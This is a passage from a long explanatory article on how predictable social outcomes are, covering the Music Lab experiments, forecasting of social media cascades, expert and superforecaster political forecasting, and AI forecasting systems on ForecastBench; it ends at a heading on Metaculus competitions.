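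The jump was largest on geometry questions, which many participants could not answer on their own, and smaller in matters of taste. Copying makes more sense for people who know little. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city who chooses a busy restaurant. Bestseller lists and headlines about who is ahead in the polls could create jumps even where people have tastes of their own, because they emphasize the ranking rather than the size of the lead. No general theory yet covers markets with many options, such as the one with 48 songs.

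### From artificial worlds to real markets

Unlike the visitors to Music Lab, real audiences usually know the singer, the author or the party, so it is much easier to predict that a star's next album will sell than to pick the next star from a list of unknown bands. But early luck may have helped build the star's following, in which case the album is easier to predict partly because that luck has already had its effect. Macy and colleagues likewise accept that deep religious and ideological commitments shape opinions on long-standing issues such as abortion. Their results apply to new issues, before the parties have taken sides.

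The stakes were also low, since the downloads were free and the online survey had no consequences. People may rely more on their own judgement when a choice matters, and the prediction game suggests that closer attention to content makes outcomes more predictable. But in the grant competition, which involved serious money and careful reviewers, a narrow early win still had lasting effects. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets because of advertising, reviews and media coverage. That would not necessarily make hits harder to predict, because a forecaster can find out which songs have a large marketing budget.

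Music Lab's worlds were isolated from one another, whereas listeners in different countries share charts and playlists. Contact between the worlds would have made their results more alike, but the results might have converged on whichever song happened to get ahead first, and nobody could have named that song beforehand. Similar results in connected markets are therefore weak evidence that the winner was predictable.

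The experiments still leave forecasters a good deal to predict. All eight ranked-list worlds were more unequal than any of the grid worlds, so the ranked list reliably produced bigger hits, even though different songs became hits in different worlds. *Predictability of Complex Systems* describes this pattern as common: the overall statistics are regular, but the response to any single event is not. A record company with hundreds of new songs can plan for a few large hits without knowing which they will be. In politics, someone might correctly predict that the parties will divide over a new technology but not know which of them will support it.

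## Can anyone predict which posts will spread online?

Unlike the music experiments, social media provide records of real successes and failures, often down to each share. Researchers call a chain of shares a cascade. For example, someone posts a photo, some of their friends share it, and then some of those friends' friends share it too. Studies have reached opposite conclusions about how predictable cascades are, partly because some researchers forecast a post's success before anyone had shared it, while others waited until it had begun to spread.

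### After sharing has begun

Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, studied public photos on Facebook. They needed a question without a trivial answer. Almost all cascades stay small, so a model that always predicts "small" will nearly always be right. They therefore waited until a photo had a certain number of reshares, k, and predicted whether it would reach twice that number. Cascade sizes roughly follow a power law with an exponent α, for which:

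share of cascades with at least k reshares that reach s = (k ÷ s)^(α − 1)

On Facebook, α was about 2, so about half of the cascades that reached any given size went on to double. Guessing whether a cascade would double would therefore be right 50% of the time, whatever its current size.

The sample contained 150,572 photos from June 2013, each with at least five reshares. From the first five, the model correctly predicted whether a photo would reach ten 79.5% of the time. The timing of those early reshares alone gave nearly the same accuracy (78.0%), while the image and caption alone were almost no help (55.8%). Predictions were more accurate for photos posted by company and celebrity pages (over 80%) than for those posted by ordinary users (just under 70%).

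Accuracy rose as the researchers observed more of the cascade, even though the target also rose. A model with 25 reshares to learn from had to predict whether there would be another 25. The larger sample helps because averages over 25 people are less noisy than averages over five. If reshares arrive independently at a steady rate, an estimate of that rate from five reshares is typically off by about 45% (1/√5), and an estimate from 25 by 20%. The number of reshares still to come also varies less, relative to the expected number, when the expected number is larger.

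Early reshares made it much harder to predict which photos would spread the most among those that eventually passed 1,000 reshares than among those that passed 100. Accuracy rose steadily with each additional reshare observed, so a small early sample did not provide most of the benefit.

Cheng and colleagues also found 983 photos that different people had uploaded at least ten times. As in the Music Lab experiment, copies of the same photo had very unequal success. After the first few reshares, a model could pick the most successful of ten copies half the time, compared with 10% by guessing. The comparison with Music Lab is loose, because these copies started with different audiences and the largest cascade tended to come from an early upload. A forecaster could therefore have known some causes of the inequality in advance.

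### Before anyone has shared it

*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "peeking" for forecasting a process from its own early results. A film's opening weekend, for example, is a good guide to its total takings but comes too late to help anyone choose which film to make. Peeking works because early success tends to continue, whether it came from quality or luck.

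Martin and colleagues therefore tried to predict the number of retweets before a tweet went out. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular English-language websites. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. These were the results for their best type of model:

| Information used | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Content, including how well the same link had done before | below 0.05 |
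| Basic facts about the poster, such as number of followers | nearly 0.2 |
| Poster's past success added | 0.42 |
| The same, for the 183 million tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

Past success meant the average number of retweets for the person's last 200 tweets. This number alone predicted almost as well as all the information combined, so the model was mostly predicting that people who usually get many retweets would get many again. That helps to tell a celebrity's tweet from a stranger's, but it is much less useful for telling which of the celebrity's tweets will spread widely.

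Martin and colleagues take the strength of this single variable as a sign that much of the remaining error is chance. But a tie may only mean that all the models lacked the same facts, as with the simple models of reoffending. They also cite an earlier Twitter study whose predictions were almost perfectly calibrated, although its R-squared was only 0.34, and infer that some of its error could not be eliminated. Calibration is weak evidence for this, because a forecast of 15% for each of the 100 families in the eviction example was also perfectly calibrated, and one extra question still improved it.

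### A simulated Twitter

Martin and colleagues looked directly for a limit on prediction by building an artificial network of 7 million accounts, with a few huge followings and many small ones, as on Twitter. Someone posts an item, and each follower shares it with a fixed probability. Each new sharer's followers then share it with the same probability, until no one new shares it. The item's appeal, R₀, is the average number of new sharers that each sharer produces.

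The researchers simulated 1,000 cascades for each combination of poster and appeal, 8 billion in all. A forecaster who knows the network, the poster and the item's exact appeal can do no better than predict the average cascade size for that combination. The variation in size among the 1,000 cascades is the irreducible error.

This ideal forecaster had an R-squared of 0.93 when every item had the same appeal, set to match the average cascade on Twitter. The score is probably so high because follower counts differ so much that knowing who posted an item is enough to predict most of the variation in how widely it spreads. If one follower in 10,000 shares an item, an account with a million followers can expect about 100 direct shares, give or take ten, and an account with 1,000 followers will usually get none.

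But R-squared fell to 0.60 when appeal averaged 0.2 and varied by 15% between items, even though the forecaster still knew each item's appeal exactly. Martin and colleagues think this is because more appealing items produce cascades that are larger but also more erratic. A standard model of branching shows the effect. If the number of new sharers per sharer follows a Poisson distribution with average R₀, then:

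average cascade size = 1 ÷ (1 − R₀)

variance of cascade size = R₀ ÷ (1 − R₀)³

Raising R₀ from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the average cascade size by only a third, from 1.25 to 1.67, but multiplies the variance by nearly five, from 0.39 to 1.85. The variance probably rises more steeply in a network with a few enormous accounts, since a longer cascade is more likely to reach one of them.

The ceiling fell further when the forecaster could only estimate an item's appeal. With R₀ at 0.3, R-squared dropped from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in the estimate rose from 20% to 30% of the true value. The test is a little artificial because every item had the same true appeal, and a forecaster who knew that could have ignored the faulty estimates.

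Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic ceilings are close to the 0.48 they achieved. Their simulation makes this plausible but does not establish it, because the ceiling depends heavily on how much posts vary in appeal, which nobody had measured on Twitter. The simulation also treats each decision to share as a random draw, so its ceiling, like the one in Music Lab, applies only to a forecaster who does not know how each individual will act.

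### One dataset, opposite verdicts

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions even with the same posts and the same model. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) returned to the Twitter data with one linear model based on the poster's past success. They varied what to predict (a cascade's size or whether it passes some threshold), which unpopular tweets to leave out, and how to score the result. Researchers normally make these choices without much comment. Under one set of choices, a researcher could call the predictions "extremely accurate", while under another the same model left 60% of the variance unexplained.

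As with deaths and violent crime, accuracy is the easiest score to inflate. Fewer than 3% of the cascades reached ten retweets, so a model that predicts every cascade will fall short of ten is right more than 97% of the time.

The ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it does not depend on how rare successes are. The PR AUC, which averages precision over every level of recall, does depend on how rare they are, and guessing scores only the share of cases that succeed.

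*Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty, 2025) covers 46,578 memes from 25 Reddit communities. About 5% of them went viral by the paper's definition. Half an hour after posting, the best model had a ROC AUC of 0.92 but a PR AUC of only 0.43. A model with that ROC AUC might find 80% of the viral memes while wrongly flagging 12% of the others. Among 1,000 memes, that would be 38 correct flags and 114 false alarms.

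The measures can also disagree about which information is most useful. These are the results two hours after posting:

| Information used | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image, text and context | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Poster, community and position on the site | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Timing, including early votes and comments | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Everything | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The poster and community are slightly more informative than timing by ROC AUC, but timing is much more informative by PR AUC because it is better at identifying the few memes most likely to go viral.

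With all inputs included, the model's PR AUC reached 0.80 after seven hours. Dogan and colleagues kept their prediction target fixed, so by then the inputs already included part of the outcome. Cheng and colleagues instead moved their target further away as a cascade grew.

Hofman and colleagues recommend that researchers first decide what a prediction is for, and then report several measures. A moderator trying to catch a harmful rumour while it is spreading can use its early shares, but someone deciding what to post has no shares to go on yet. Early-warning results may also not apply to new posts. *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (2026), which predicts growth after 30 minutes, found a larger improvement for cascades that already had at least 15 posts, and cautions against expecting the same improvement for new or quiet ones.

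### What language and multimodal models add

Older models might have done badly at predicting a post's spread from its content because they could not interpret jokes or pictures. Models trained on huge amounts of text and images should do better. So far, their improvement is clearer in predicting how people respond to a post than in predicting how far it will spread.

Dogan and colleagues used Google's Gemini to label each meme's image, tone and topic, and also trained neural networks directly on the images and text. Neither approach had a PR AUC above 0.13, a limit they call a "content ceiling". This limit applies to the models they tested, including BERT, a language model from 2018. A current model might make better predictions from the same memes.

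*Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for predicting the popularity of discussions on Bluesky and in three Reddit communities. The paper's own model combines text, images, timing and the structure of replies. Given only the opening post and facts about its author and timing, the model barely beat a simple neural network at predicting how broad a Bluesky discussion would become (a squared error of 0.430 against 0.435, on a logarithmic scale). On Reddit, its error was 6 to 13% lower than the simple network's. Adding twenty minutes of replies reduced the Bluesky error to 0.239, a far larger improvement than the better model had given.

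On Bluesky, Sahu and colleagues also tested multimodal language models in three ways: without examples, with four similar past posts as examples, and after further training on the task. All three versions did worse than the specialised model on every measure of popularity. The language models received each discussion as text, and the researchers suspect that this made its timing and structure harder to use.

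Content matters more when the posts being compared are otherwise similar. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing*, paired Reddit posts that shared YouTube videos, controlling for community, time of posting and the popularity of the video. They then used only the titles to predict which post in each pair had scored higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A version of BERT trained on thousands of such pairs was right 74% of the time, and GPT-4o, a much larger but now old model without this training, was right 59% of the time. Hu and colleagues had removed posts that copied the video's title and pairs whose titles were very similar. When they put the copied titles back, BERT's accuracy fell to 65%.

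This result is compatible with the finding that content explains only a tiny fraction of the variance in how widely posts spread on Twitter. Suppose a good title doubles a post's expected number of shares and half of all posts have one, while differences in audience typically raise or lower that number tenfold. On a logarithmic scale (base 10), titles then contribute about 0.02 to the variance and audiences contribute 1. Titles would explain only 2% of the variance, but they would often determine which of two posts with the same audience did better.

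Newer models have also improved predictions of how viewers respond to a video. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement Prediction of Short Videos with Large Multimodal Models*, predicted what share of Snapchat viewers would watch a video for more than five seconds, without data on early viewers. Their combination of models had a correlation of 0.71 with the true shares, compared with 0.67 for an earlier method using hand-picked features. The two methods therefore explained about 51% and 44% of the variation. This share is relatively easy to predict because it averages over many viewers, so one person's whim hardly affects it. It doesn't measure how many people the video reaches.

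Better estimates of appeal would improve predictions of spread, but in the simulation even moderate errors in those estimates made predictions much less accurate, and Sun and colleagues could explain only about half of the variation in viewers' responses. Appeal may also change from day to day. According to *Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (2026), Reddit posts were more likely to go viral if they matched a current spike in Wikipedia page views. A forecaster trying to predict which posts will succeed next month would therefore also need to predict some of next month's news.

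### Do platforms have an advantage?

A platform has information that outsiders lack. Cheng and colleagues, two of whom worked at Facebook, had data on how many people had seen each photo and how quickly. Using only the rate of views, they predicted with 72% accuracy whether a photo's reshares would double. If two photos have five reshares each, a platform can use view counts to tell a dull photo that many people ignored from a good one that few people saw, but an outsider who sees only the reshares can't.

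Platforms also change the recommendation rules that outsiders are trying to learn. X often revises its algorithm, so the growth patterns estimated in *Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) apply only to posts on X from November 2025 to January 2026. X's engineers would know about a revision before it took effect.

A platform can also partly decide the outcome. Suppose it commits to showing a post to 10 million people and first shows it to 10,000 of them, chosen at random. If 100 share it, the platform can estimate the sharing rate at 1%, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, and expect about 100,000 direct shares, give or take 10,000. Most of this accuracy comes from fixing the size of the audience. The rest comes from the test audience, which can only be used once the post exists, so this is still peeking. Someone choosing between ideas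 for posts would gain much less.

Platforms usually set a rule that gives more exposure to posts that do well early, and users' reactions determine which posts benefit. In the Music Lab experiment, ranking songs by downloads made success more unequal and apparently less predictable. A recommendation algorithm could have the same effect. If so, its designers might know exactly how it works and still be unable to predict which posts will spread.

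Cheng and colleagues' study is the closest to a public test of how well a platform can predict which posts will spread, but it covers only photos that people had already begun to share, and it did not vary how widely Facebook showed them. A platform could run a better test by showing the same new posts to several large, separate groups of randomly chosen users. If different posts succeeded in different groups under the normal algorithm, but the same posts succeeded in every group when all posts got equal exposure, the algorithm would be amplifying the effects of chance.

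## How well do experts and forecasting teams foresee political events?

Most of the evidence about how well anyone can foresee politics comes from people who wrote down probabilities and waited to see what happened. Researchers can't repeat an election or the start of a war the way a platform can show the same post to several separate groups. Many political events also have few close precedents, which leaves little data for a statistical model.

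### Tetlock's study of experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, including journalists, economists and intelligence analysts. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts typically divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions. The blog post *the dismal performance* (2010) gives 82,361, probably because it counts each of the three ratings separately.

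The experts struggled to outperform people from other fields, and they had trouble beating simple base rates when predicting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, rules that merely extrapolated from the recent past beat them, and more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin.

Many writers sum up the study by comparing the experts with dart-throwing chimps. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, calls them "barely more predictive". But Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, deny that the study showed experts were no better than chimps. The scoring may explain part of the confusion, since a knowledgeable forecaster can score worse than someone who guesses.

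### Calibration and discrimination

Besides calibration (whether events happen as often as stated), a good forecaster needs discrimination, which some authors call resolution. It measures how well the forecaster separates the events that happen from those that do not. The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty is the score from always stating the average rate, so it depends on the questions and not on the forecaster.

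Suppose half of 100 events happen, and an expert sorts them into 50 likely ones, of which 65% happen, and 50 unlikely ones, of which 35% happen. If she states 65% and 35%, her Brier score is 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.2275, slightly better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. If she is overconfident and states 95% and 5%, her calibration error adds 0.30² = 0.09 and her score rises to 0.3175. This is worse than saying 50% every time, although she tells likely events from unlikely ones just as well as before. Her overconfidence is easy to correct, so her poor score would be misleading evidence about how predictable the events were.

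Tetlock's best-known finding is that experts' accuracy varied with their style of thinking. He called experts who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily "foxes". The foxes had better calibration and discrimination, so caution alone does not explain their lead. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) reports that the hedgehogs did worse than random guessing and the foxes did slightly better.

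Thinking style correlated with accuracy in this group, but Tetlock could not assign experts to be foxes or hedgehogs, so the result does not show that a hedgehog would improve by thinking like a fox. It also does not show how accurate a forecaster could become. Tetlock and his co-authors pointed out in 2014 that the study had no prizes or public winners, and that he had to promise the experts anonymity. It measured how professionals usually forecast, which may be far below what is achievable with effort and good methods.

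### The intelligence agencies' tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a much better test of how accurate forecasts can be. From 2011 to 2015, university groups competed in it to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, 2023) reports that the competition involved more than 20,000 forecasters, 500 questions and a million forecasts.

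The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. Volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree answered questions such as whether the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, would leave office before 1 January 2012. The 199 questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could update their answers at any time.

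The project randomly assigned most volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without training. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the project put the 60 most accurate forecasters, about the top 2%, into five teams of "superforecasters".

Mellers and colleagues sum the Brier score over both possible answers, so the table gives half of their figures to match the scale used so far. It covers the second year and only questions open for at least a month:

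| Brier score | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Teams, no training | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained forecasters were in the last. So some of the information that untrained forecasters used only near the end must have been available much earlier, at least as clues. The comparison is approximate because people chose which questions to answer.

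The scores of the top 2% did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if these people had only been lucky in the first. But they were also working together for the first time, and they knew that the project had picked them out as the best. Their lead over the other teams therefore combines talent with any benefit from good colleagues and an elite title. The 2014 overview lists the effect of the title as an open question.

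According to the same overview, recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them, and having them work in teams or prediction markets each brought a gain of roughly 10%. Better ways of combining forecasts added 35% over a simple average. The most important of these methods moves the average away from 50%. If an event starts at even odds and two forecasters each find separate evidence that justifies 70%, their average is 70%. But someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the odds, giving (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is 84%. If both forecasters had read the same newspaper article, 70% would still be right, so how far to move the average depends on how much their information overlaps.

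The project's best method beat the simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other research groups by 40%. Treating the accuracy of those untrained people as the limit of political foresight would therefore have set the limit far too low. The same objection applies to limits inferred from the experts in the 2005 study, though the two studies cannot be compared directly because the earlier one asked about events one to five years away.

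### Bias, information and noise

In principle, the project's forecasters could have improved by finding better information or by making better use of the information they had. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model to separate these possibilities.

They illustrate information, bias and noise with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters estimate the chance of two heads. With no information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These answers vary with the outcome, so the variation reflects information. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin favours heads will give answers that are too high on average, which is bias. A third forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. This forecaster's answers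 also vary between 0% and 50%, but independently of the outcome, so the variation is noise.

For real events, the model imagines adding up every relevant fact, past and future, with the event happening if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees some of these facts and misjudges others. An information value of 1 means knowing everything that determines the outcome. Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts made 30 days before each question closed, treating "yes" as a change from the status quo:

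| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (0 is best) | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information (1 is best) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise (0 is best) | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Lower noise accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage, lower bias for about a third, and better information for a sixth. Training improved individuals' forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, although it was designed to correct biases, and it added no information. A plausible reason is that people who start from base rates, and who know that 95% means odds of 19 to 1, turn their hunches into more consistent probabilities.

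About a fifth of these questions ended in change, so always stating 20% would have scored 0.16. The average untrained individual did worse than that, with an R-squared of about −0.2, while the average superforecaster's was about 0.5. The comparison is slightly unfair to both groups because nobody knew the rate of change in advance. In one of the project's most quoted figures, its best method was on the right side of 50% for 86% of daily forecasts, but always predicting "no change" would have been right about 80% of the time.

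Bias and noise are both forms of learning error, and averaging forecasts is an easy way to remove noise. In a follow-up study, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by removing noise. Prediction markets and more elaborate methods also reduce bias and extract more information.

But by the model's formula, removing all of superforecasters' remaining bias and noise would lower their expected Brier score by only about a fifth, from 0.13 to 0.10. The rest of their error would come from missing information. These figures are rough, partly because the model's expected scores, 0.25 for untrained individuals and 0.13 for superforecasters, are both well above the actual ones. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term might include patterns that their model leaves out, though their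 checks on simulated data make them doubt that this explains the result.

The information value of 0.60 estimates what very good forecasters extracted from mostly public sources a month ahead, and Satopää and colleagues describe it only as roughly what humans can achieve in this setting. It does not measure how much of the missing information anyone could have obtained, because they count facts that are unavailable at the time as aleatory uncertainty, or chance. For a volunteer reading the news, that would include a decision that a president has already made but told only two advisers. A spy might learn of that decision, but nobody could learn of one that the president will make next week in response to an event that has not yet happened.

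### How accuracy falls with time

Every group's scores in the tournament improved as a question neared its end, but those forecasts covered only months. Tetlock had also asked small groups about the distant future in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. In the 2023 paper, Tetlock and colleagues report the results for two topics: which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and which would lose territory or see their borders change.

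The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly. Nobody could name the American president 25 years ahead, but someone might know which countries were close to building a nuclear bomb. Participants spent about a minute on each country and estimated the chance of a change within 5, 10 and 25 years.

| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New nuclear powers** (share of cases) | 2% | 10% | 12% |
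| Always stating that share | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| **Border changes** (share of cases) | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Always stating that share | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Brier scores rise with time partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five. R-squared, which allows for this, fell from about two-thirds at ten years to half at 25 for specialists on nuclear weapons. For border changes, it fell from roughly a third to about an eighth, and specialists had no advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on engineering that specialists understand, whereas there is no comparable body of knowledge about when borders change.

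A simple model shows why the decline can be so uneven. Suppose a forecaster knows only the current value of some variable, and its correlation from one year to the next is ρ. If nothing else connects the years, the best possible R-squared for a forecast h years ahead is:

R² = ρ^(2h)

If the correlation from one year to the next is 0.98, R-squared is still 0.36 after 25 years, but if the correlation is 0.7, R-squared falls to 0.03 after only five. Political foresight therefore has no single time limit. How fast it declines depends on how quickly new events outweigh the conditions forecasters can already observe.

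Some of the long-range error also came from faulty reasoning. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who put the chance at 10% or more for the first five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods, so better arithmetic might have helped them. The nuclear weapons specialists' estimates came closest to the formula.

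This is weak evidence for a general ability to see decades ahead. The specialists on nuclear weapons numbered only four in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, and the lists of candidates included some that were easy to rule out, such as Sweden. Tetlock and colleagues found that the specialists kept their lead when the scoring treated Iran as having acquired a bomb, which it might nearly have done. But if a nuclear war had occurred before 2022, the same specialists would have scored worse than the others, because they had thought such a war less likely. We cannot tell whether they judged that risk correctly or were lucky, because we can observe only one history.

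### Experts against straight lines

A newer test followed superforecasters beyond the usual horizon of a few months. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, some as far ahead as 2100. In a 2025 report, the organisers scored the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by the middle of that year. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, though it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

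Both groups also made large errors in the same direction. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did in July 2025. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Faster AI progress in general raised the results on all the AI questions, so the 38 questions provide less evidence than 38 independent ones would.

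Few of these questions concerned politics, and many asked about slow trends or rare events that did not occur, which simple rules predict well. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an advantage over three months will persist over three years. Accuracy on the 38 questions was also unrelated to people's estimates of the risks by 2100, so a good short-term record so far helps little in deciding whose long-term warnings to believe.

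Social scientists also had trouble forecasting better than a straight-line projection. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), 86 teams received just over three years of monthly American data on 12 variables, including political polarization, support for each party, life satisfaction and racial bias. In May 2020, they forecast the next 12 months. The organisers compared their forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and three simple rules: the historical average, a random walk (the latest value plus random changes like those in the past) and a straight line fitted to past data.

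The scientists beat all three rules on only one of the 12 variables, explicit bias about gender and careers. On eight variables, they were no better than the public. In a second round that November, 120 teams forecast the following six months and beat all three rules on five variables, all concerning racial or gender bias. On polarization, their average error was about twice that of a straight line. Even the five best forecasts for each variable were less accurate than a straight line about half the time.

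The first year of the pandemic was unusually hard to forecast, and the Forecasting Collaborative accepted social and behavioural scientists of all kinds, many with no forecasting experience. About half of the teams relied on theory or intuition alone. Teams that modelled past data were more accurate, as were teams that used simpler models, had published on the subject or had taken part in earlier tournaments. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. The results show that training in social science is not enough to beat a simple rule, but not how well a team like the Good Judgment Project's would have done.

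Both rounds covered November 2020 to April 2021, which allows an unusually clean test of whether newer information improves forecasts. Teams that took part in both rounds had 22% less error for these six months when they forecast them in the autumn than in May. But within the May forecasts, error was larger for the first six months than for the last six. Many of the variables jumped early in the pandemic and then moved back towards their old levels, so forecasts based on the past were more accurate for the later months. Forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they look, but a sudden shock can make the near future harder to predict than the period after it.

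Party support was among the hardest variables to forecast, even though the data came from many representative national polls. The data for several easier variables came from volunteers on a website, so poor measurement is unlikely to explain why the political variables were difficult. Variables that had fluctuated more in the past tended to be harder to predict, but the relationship was weak.

### Which questions get asked

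Forecasters' scores depend on the questions they are asked, and tournament organisers need questions with clear answers that arrive soon enough to score. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, IARPA's questions mostly concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organisers picked ones for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

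Leaving out near-certain outcomes makes politics look less predictable than it is. Most of the world's governments will still be in office next week, and almost no pair of neighbouring countries will be at war. A forecaster who averages 0.20 on 100 difficult questions would, with the same knowledge, average about 0.03 overall if the organisers added 900 easy ones on which she averaged 0.01.

Specialists forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons 25 years ahead had an R-squared of about 0.5, as did the average superforecaster forecasting a month ahead. The choice of questions explains why the scores are similar even though politics is not equally predictable at both distances. The specialists' list included countries that had given up their nuclear programmes, while the superforecasters were asked about events that the organisers expected to be uncertain. Comparisons between forecasters are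 more reliable when everyone answers the same questions at the same time. This also applies to AI forecasters, which de Neufville, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), considers close to the best humans.

Other omissions make politics look more predictable. Many of the most important questions are too vague to score, such as whether a reform will weaken a democracy. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, examined old long-range forecasts, it found that many were too imprecise to score and that others would have needed data nobody had kept. Tournament organisers also tend to ask about disputes already in the news. A forecaster in 2010 could have put a probability on an uprising in Tunisia only if someone had thought to ask about Tunisia. Deciding which specific possibilities to consider is a large part of foresight, and organisers do most of this before the forecasters begin.

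Tetlock and colleagues note that nobody knows how to define the set of all possible questions about politics, so the problem can't be solved by drawing questions from it at random. They suggest instead that skeptics of long-range forecasting and believers in it take turns choosing difficult but fair questions for each other. This would balance the two camps' biases, but the list would still omit surprises that neither camp had imagined.

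## Have AI forecasters reached a ceiling or only the human level?

By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting world events about as accurately as the best people. If people were already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI forecasters will stop improving at about this level, but if people were still far from that limit, AI forecasters will soon surpass them.

The evidence that AI forecasters have caught up with humans comes mainly from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, and from two competitions on the forecasting website Metaculus.

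### ForecastBench

The institute asks 500 questions in each round. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from templates about share prices, economic statistics, armed conflict and other regularly updated data. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Developers may give their AI systems search tools, extra training or anything else that helps.

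The score is a rescaled Brier score, on which 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns 50:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

In October 2026, Harford reported forecasting scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.10 for the first two groups, 0.14 for ordinary people and 0.15 for the untuned models. Harford considers people and computers much closer to guessing than to perfection, but this depends on the scale. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and perfect forecasts give 0, so a score of 0.10 is 60% of the way from guessing to perfection, although always saying 50% is easy to beat.

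The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then weighs their reasoning. The institute's test comparing this system with superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these results is good evidence of a difference in accuracy, but they do not prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

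On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in early results. The institute considers its results more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI surpassing them.

### The two Metaculus competitions

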